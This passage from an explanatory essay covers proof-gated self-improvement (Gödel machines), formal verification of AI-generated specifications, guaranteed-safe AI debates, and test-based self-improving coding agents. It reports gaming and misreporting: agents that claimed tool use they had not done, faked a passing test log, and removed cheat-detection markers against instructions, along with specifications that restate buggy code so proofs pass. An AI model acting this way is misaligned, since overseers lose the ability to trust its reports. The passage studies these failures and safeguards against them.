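| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 |

In more than half of the false approvals, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, so the proof showed only that the program matched a faulty specification. In the rest, the specification was too weak to exclude the error.

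GPT-5.5 let through the fewest wrong programs, but its specifications weren't necessarily much better. A wrong program also fails verification if the specification has an unrelated error or the proof is too hard. For each model, only about a quarter of the 903 programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful to the task. They couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, partly because many were complex, so its true share may be higher. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may understate what these models can do.

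In the same study, correct programs passed verification more often when the models were given only the code (22.7%) than when they were also given the task (18.5%). One task defines a diamond shape step by step, by adding a border of cells to the previous shape, and asks for the number of cells in the nth shape. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that repeated this formula, and the verifier proved it at once. Given the task as well, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition. That specification is a better test of whether the program is right, but the proof needs induction and the verifier could not find it. A system that rewards successful proofs therefore encourages specifications that restate the code.

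### Proofs about the world outside the computer

These gaps are small compared with the gaps in a proof about an AI system's effects on people. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI only in forms that provably meet safety requirements. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a tool extracted, as ordinary code, the method a trained system used to add numbers. A proof in Dafny then showed that this code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He argues that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, as selling drugs without them already is.

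*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The counterparts in a Gödel machine are its axioms about the environment and hardware, its utility function and its proof checker.

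In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification breaks down when a proof requires a model of the world. Proofs about adding numbers need no such model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, a prover would need accurate models and data about the starting conditions, which are very difficult to obtain. He thinks engineers have understood these limits for decades.

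Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the proposal, since a safety specification may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. This answers the complaint that the approach demands certainty, but the proved probability still depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong. The overall chance of disaster could then be about 1%, and reducing the proved figure to one in a billion would hardly change it.

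Another reply is to use a model that covers every possibility instead of predicting exactly what will happen. Researchers call this a sound over-approximation. As an example, take a robot that can see 10 metres ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance. Its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ measures the grip of the floor. If the axioms say that μ is always 0.7, as on a dry floor, T can prove that 11.7 metres per second is safe. On ice with μ = 0.1, a robot at that speed would need 70 metres to stop. If the axioms say only that μ is at least 0.1, the proof still holds on the ice, but it allows at most 4.4 metres per second everywhere. If the axioms allow any value of μ down to 0, no positive speed is provably safe.

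A broader model is more likely to include the real world, but it also leaves fewer useful actions that T can prove safe. The dispute is largely about whether a model for advanced AI can be broad enough to include the real world and still let T prove useful actions safe. One commenter on the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Another called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both feasible and informative, but liked the post's plan to monitor systems while they run. A third thought the part about software security was worth saving.

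Software security is the strongest case for formal verification because engineers designed computers to follow exact rules, and Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries already show that AI can verify some properties at scale. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favors formal verification as one method among several, but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim".

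Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement in first-order logic has a proof from given axioms if it is true in every structure that fits those axioms. A robot may in fact never hurt anyone, but if the axioms also fit a world in which it does, there is no proof from them that it is safe. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a proof of every safety property that a system really has, although some supporters appeal to it for that guarantee.

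Incompleteness in arithmetic has the same explanation. The axioms of T fit the natural numbers, but they also fit other number systems, and in some of these an extra, infinitely large "number" counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. This is why T cannot prove Con(T). A description of numbers or floors that leaves too much open therefore leaves the machine unable to prove some improvements. If the description wrongly excludes the real case, the machine can prove things that are false.

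### Rejecting good changes and accepting bad ones

Designers can correct a wrong rejection more easily than a wrong acceptance, because a rejected improvement remains available. They can add an axiom later, and the machine can then adopt the rewrite it could not justify before. An accepted mistake may delete the old program or the checker, or change the conditions under which the machine accepts later rewrites. Even a hundred rejections leave the machine's code unchanged, whereas three accepted updates halved the true score in Moser and colleagues' example.

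Harmful changes that the machine accepts are also harder to notice than improvements it misses. Its designers can see when the search has found nothing, but a harmful change comes with a valid proof and a rising score, just as a real improvement would.

Keeping the old program can also be unsafe. If it has a security flaw that attackers are using, rejecting the repair for lack of a proof prolongs the damage. The designer can reduce this risk by giving the machine a safe fallback that needs no new proof, such as disconnecting from the network. For most rewrites that only make a program faster or more capable, missing an improvement does far less harm than accepting a harmful change.

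### What better provers do to the gap

A better prover finds more proofs from the same axioms, including proofs for changes that count as improvements only because the goal or the world is described wrongly. These proofs can be short. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative answer. A program that always returns 0 is fast and trivial to verify, while one that finds the largest number needs a loop and a longer proof. The Gödel machine's initial search favours short proof techniques, so it may well find the shortcut first.

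A weak prover gives some accidental protection against errors in the goal or world description, because the machine makes few changes of any kind. That protection disappears as proof search takes less computation. If the machine's axioms contradict each other, a better prover would also find the contradiction sooner, and could then prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

Human programmers have a further safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate a property only if the program has a bug and the specification or the verification tool has a matching error that hides it. Such a match is unlikely when people write both with care. A self-modifier weakens this safeguard because it tries many programs and keeps those with the highest provable utility. If one of them earns a large reward through an error in the specification, the search favors that program,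 which makes a match more likely than it would be by chance.

But people can also use a better prover to examine the specification before the machine relies on it. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. If the damaged program passes, the specification probably fails to require something the original program did. To rediscover that IronFleet's specification allows duplicate requests, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. Each attempt requires another verification run, so proofs that take less compute make such tests practical for larger systems.

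The researchers also proved that IronFleet's specification, combined with that of a counter program, allows the counter to show any number after a single request to add one. Anyone who reads this can see that something is missing. A prover could produce many simple consequences like this one, and people could look for those they did not intend.

Better provers can also make more faithful specifications usable. A stronger verifier could have proved that the program met the step-by-step specification of the diamond shape, which would have left less reason to prefer one that repeats the program's formula. Better provers could also let designers verify the code that connects a program to its network and disk, or assume less about the environment, which requires harder proofs.

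All these uses need information about the goal or the world from a source independent of the program. Wang and colleagues tried a method in which a model worked out the requirements from the task alone, then wrote a specification and revised it in response to the verifier. For correct programs, the revisions increased GPT-5.5's successes from 110 to 166 out of 500. For incorrect programs, where success meant writing a specification faithful to the task, its successes fell from 256 to 251 out of 903, although the two weaker models improved. When the program is wrong, a failed proof may be the right result, and a model that keeps revising the specification until the proof succeeds can remove the part that exposed the error.

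The effect of a better prover therefore depends on what designers use it for first. They can close some gaps before the machine acts on them by using the prover to test the axioms and study what the specification permits. If they instead fix the specification and use the prover only to find rewrites with higher provable utility, it will find the remaining gaps, and the machine will have changed its code before the designers notice.

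## What is gained and risked by accepting changes without proof?

People adopt new software and new methods all the time without proving they are improvements. Schmidhuber nevertheless thinks the proof requirement hardly limits the Gödel machine, because if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". His paper ends with the stronger claim that if no provably good rewrite exists, people will not find one.

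### What people can do without a proof

People can use a rewrite without proving it correct, even though, as Schmidhuber points out, those who reason from the same axioms can't prove more than the machine can. The guarded program q sorts every list correctly and runs more than 20 times as fast as insertion sort, but T cannot prove that it is correct. A programmer who tried q on a million lists and found no mistakes would have good reason to install it, while a checker that accepts only proofs in T would have to reject it.

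People have adopted many useful methods on this kind of evidence. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Companies used it for decades because it was fast on their problems. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the standard version takes exponential time. A rule requiring proof of speed on all inputs would have correctly excluded the method, but companies would have lost a very useful tool.

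The risk is that a change can be wrong despite good evidence for it. In 2011 Java adopted Timsort, a faster method for sorting lists of objects that Python had used since 2002. Four years later, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that the Java version never crashes, and found that it does on certain lists of about 67 million entries, a mistake that years of use and testing had not removed.

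New axioms carry a similar risk. William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom in the late 1960s, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC. A self-modifier that had added this axiom to ZFC could have proved that any rewrite was an improvement, because contradictory axioms prove every statement, true or false.

Schmidhuber doesn't know whether people are probabilistic Gödel machines, but he thinks they had better be, with a formal system for uncertainty that differs from the traditional one. If they are, a designer could write down people's rules for weighing evidence and give them to the machine as axioms.

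T can prove part of what such rules need. For example, a routine that fails on more than one in a million random lists has less than a 5% chance of passing three million random tests. This sampling theorem holds whether or not T can prove the routine correct. But the target theorem is about expected reward, so the machine also needs an axiom about the probability, before any tests, that such a routine is faulty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one, because it doesn't allow uncertainty about what a fully known program does. With a suitable axiom, the machine could adopt q. It would also adopt some routines that pass the tests and fail later, so its gate would no longer be sound.

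People have an advantage over a fixed checker because they accept weaker grounds for a change. An ordinary program can do the same, so none of this requires human minds to exceed machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do, because people can see that a consistent system's Gödel sentence is true although the system cannot prove it. Roger Penrose later developed the argument. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and T itself proves that its Gödel sentence is true if T is consistent.

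### Systems that test their changes

Schmidhuber's group wrote such programs before he described the Gödel machine. Their success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, lets a program change itself and occasionally reviews the changes. It keeps a change only if the program has earned reward faster since that change than since the previous one it kept. If a program has earned 1 unit of reward per step over its whole life, 1.3 since its first change and 1.2 since its second, the algorithm keeps the first change and undoes the second.

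Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied measurement to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary code that lets it run commands and edit files. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the language model alone and rewrites the code around it, in three steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but every agent keeps some chance.
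2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to create a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it enters the archive. In the main experiment, such agents then attempted 50 more tasks, and the best attempted another 140.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive, so the system keeps many changes that are not improvements. A sound gate would reject these changes, but keeping them helped the search, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

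The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in existing software. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over about two weeks and 80 new agents. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. The useful changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. They also helped a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original code and 59.5% with the improved code.

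An agent with a high score won't necessarily produce descendants that score well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an agent by the combined share of tests that it and its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 60 tests and its descendants 40 of 100, while agent B has passed 24 of 60 and its descendants 60 of 100. A's own score is higher, but B and its descendants have together passed 53% of their tests, compared with 44% for A and its descendants, so the system is more likely to develop B further.

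On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this measure correlated at 0.778 with the best score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.285 for the measure in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both correlations are weighted towards agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the gap is much smaller (0.512 against 0.406).

The table shows how much each system gained and whether it had chosen its agents using the same tasks. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-bench Lite is a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

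| System | Tasks | Used to choose agents? | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | Yes | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Yes | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot, all tasks | In part | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | Yes | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Lite, only unseen tasks | No | 34.8% | 40.1% |

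Scores on the tasks used to select agents exaggerate the improvement, because an agent can be selected partly by luck or because it suits those tasks. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used for selection but 16.5 on the whole set, which is still a substantial improvement.

When both used the same language models, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds better agents, but it did use less than half the processor time.

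Schmidhuber co-authored the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, which includes a theorem connecting the system to his original Gödel machine. Under the theorem, a system that knew the expected quality of each agent's best descendant could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent's score matters. The original machine, however, has a single life, and its proof search uses up part of it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also only estimates the quality of future descendants from past tests, so it does not inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee.

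### Agents that cheat on their tests

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes two ways agents cheated. Some claimed to have used tools they had not used. One wrote a fake log of a successful test run, then later read it and concluded that its code had passed.

The researchers created a score to discourage this and told the system to raise it. The score relied on markers in the text to detect false claims. In some cases the system removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to, and one of the resulting agents received a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

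A proof gate using the same score would have had the same problem, since removing the markers provably raises the score. But a gate that relies on tests carries a further risk, because an agent can fake a test log but cannot get a sound checker to accept a fake proof.

An agent's benchmark score can overstate its usefulness even when the agent doesn't cheat. Both machines used SWE-bench Verified to choose their agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that when changes written by recent AI agents pass this benchmark's tests, the software's maintainers would still reject about half of them.

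The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Keeping the tests out of a system's reach becomes more important as the system can change more of itself.

### Measured progress in large models

The companies that build language models also choose changes by measurement, on a much larger scale. They train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then measure its loss, or prediction error, on text it has not seen. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, this has long been the company's main way of tracking progress in pretraining. On OpenAI's code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 when the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.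 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pretraining loss has recently fallen faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

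The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the test text is small and that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have affected the figures. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of later stages of training, which thezvi credits with almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, though researchers judge those stages by measurement too.

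Many of the gains would have been hard even to state as theorems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. A designer would need axioms about language, the training process and the model's future tasks to prove in advance that one collection of web pages will produce a more capable model than another.

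AI systems may already be speeding up this work. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

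The language models that now write long formal proofs were also built by accepting changes without proof. If requiring proof of changes becomes practical, it will be partly because of these models.

### When a learner becomes too flexible

A system that accepts changes on evidence avoids the incompleteness limit but faces statistical ones. One is that a learner free to use any rule can fit whatever data it has seen, so its success on those data is no evidence about new cases. Learning theorists call this flexibility capacity. A common measure of it, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels a number as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial of degree at most 9. These rules can produce every labeling of ten different numbers but not every labeling of eleven, so their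 VC dimension is 10.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that can enlarge its own family of rules. The standard guarantee is that, with enough examples, a learner will probably do almost as well as the best rule in its family, whatever the source of the data. They prove that this guarantee survives self-modification exactly when the set of all rules the learner could ever reach has limited capacity. In their example, a learner raises the degree of its polynomials whenever this improves its utility on the data at hand. Each change looks beneficial, but the degree can grow without limit.

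The system in this theorem makes a change only after formally proving that the change increases its immediate utility, so the limit also applies to systems that require proof. A valid proof that a change improves the score on past data does not show how the system will do on new data.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest accepting a change only if it improves the result on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the new family's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. This restores the guarantee if all the data are independent draws from one unchanging source and the choice of changes doesn't compromise the validation data. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet these conditions, because it tests agent after agent on the same tasks and lets them study the logs.

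The theorem is also about worst cases. Large neural networks can fit random labels and still predict well on real data, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean learning fails.

Any real computer satisfies the capacity condition. As with a finite lifetime, this removes the limit in principle, but a guarantee can still require a very large number of examples. If the modifiable code has at most n bits, the system can reach fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs, and their VC dimension is at most n. For one megabyte of code, n is 8 million, so guaranteeing a result within ten percentage points of the best program would require about 800 million examples, ignoring constant factors.

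### How many mistakes a statistical gate allows

Errors that accumulate over many changes impose another limit. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that receives a series of proposed changes. At step n, it accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ. Scrivens wants the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays limited, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting changes.

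The two aims conflict if safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the gate, because making it strict enough to accept fewer unsafe changes also excludes safe ones. Scrivens shows that TPRₙ is at most C · δₙ^β, where C and β are constants and β is below 1. If δₙ falls like 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and safe and unsafe changes look similar enough, the sums of δₙ and TPRₙ are both finite.

For a limited number of steps N, Scrivens calculates the largest expected number of safe changes that such a gate can accept:

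U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Here B is the sum of all δₙ, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula assumes that the gate receives a score for each change and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves with centres Δ standard deviations apart. With B = 1 and Δ = 1, the gate can accept about 9 safe changes in 100 steps but only about 87 in a million. A verifier that accepts half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000 in a million steps.

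This is a problem for a system that makes many changes with the same imperfect test, but the result is narrower than the contrast suggests. Scrivens concedes that a gate can meet both aims if δₙ falls more slowly, for instance like 1/(n · (ln n)²). U also counts accepted changes regardless of their value, and a few large improvements may be worth more than thousands of small ones. δₙ is the error rate on unsafe changes, so the actual risk is lower if unsafe proposals are rare.

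The theorem also assumes that the gate's evidence does not become much more informative over time. Suppose a safe change passes every test and an unsafe one passes each test with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If the gate runs 2 · log₂ n tests at step n, then δₙ is about 1/n², and these error rates add up to less than 2. The gate also accepts every safe change, so it meets both aims, and at step one million it needs only 40 tests. But an unsafe change that games the tests would pass all of them, and the gate would accept it.

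Scrivens's verifier starts from settings that people have already shown to be safe, and accepts any new settings within a distance r of them. The radius is r = m/L, where m is the safety margin of the starting settings and L is an upper bound on how fast behaviour can change as the settings change. If L is a valid bound, all accepted settings are safe. But they also stay within r of the starting settings, so even an endless series of accepted changes may bring little improvement. Someone has to verify a new starting point before the system can move further.

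The verifier and the statistical gate also use different information. Every change inside the radius is safe, so a statistical gate that measured the distance from the original settings could apply the same rule. The impossibility result holds only when the gate's input is a summary in which unsafe changes can resemble any safe one. The comparison therefore shows the value of better information about a change as much as the value of proof.

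Scrivens tried the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a change as safe if it less than doubled a standard measure of prediction error. All 50 sampled changes inside the radius were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it, so the verifier accepted only 35% of the safe changes in the sample. Even this guarantee depended on measurement, because Scrivens had estimated L from random trials, with a safety factor of five.

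### Why designers dropped the proof requirement

The success of these systems does not show that incompleteness is harmless to one that requires proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up proofs because the effect of a change depends on the language model's training and the tasks it is given. For example, a new testing tool may help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. Nobody has axioms that describe these effects well enough to derive a useful proof, and even with such axioms, the proof would probably be very hard to find. The researchers therefore had enough reason to drop the proof requirement without considering Gödel's theorem.

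Incompleteness excluded none of the improvements if we measure them by the benchmark and fix the language model's random choices, because T can prove every true claim about a fixed set of test runs. The broader claim that the agent has become a better programmer has no agreed formal statement, so we can't ask whether T can prove it.

To identify the improvements that a proof gate loses to incompleteness, researchers would need a task with a complete specification, such as sorting. One system could accept changes that pass tests, and another only changes that come with a proof. Of the changes that only the first system adopted, some would be mistakes and some would be improvements whose proofs the second system had not found. Only the rest, improvements that have no proof, would be losses due to incompleteness.

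A designer can also use both kinds of gate in one system. The designer could use tests to decide on changes to the agent's tools and methods, where no adequate formal description exists, and require a proof that changes to the test system or the mechanism that stops the agent preserve specified behaviour. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a stricter design, in which a part that the system cannot modify can evaluate and halt the rest. If the markers for detecting false claims had been in such a part, the agent could not have removed them.
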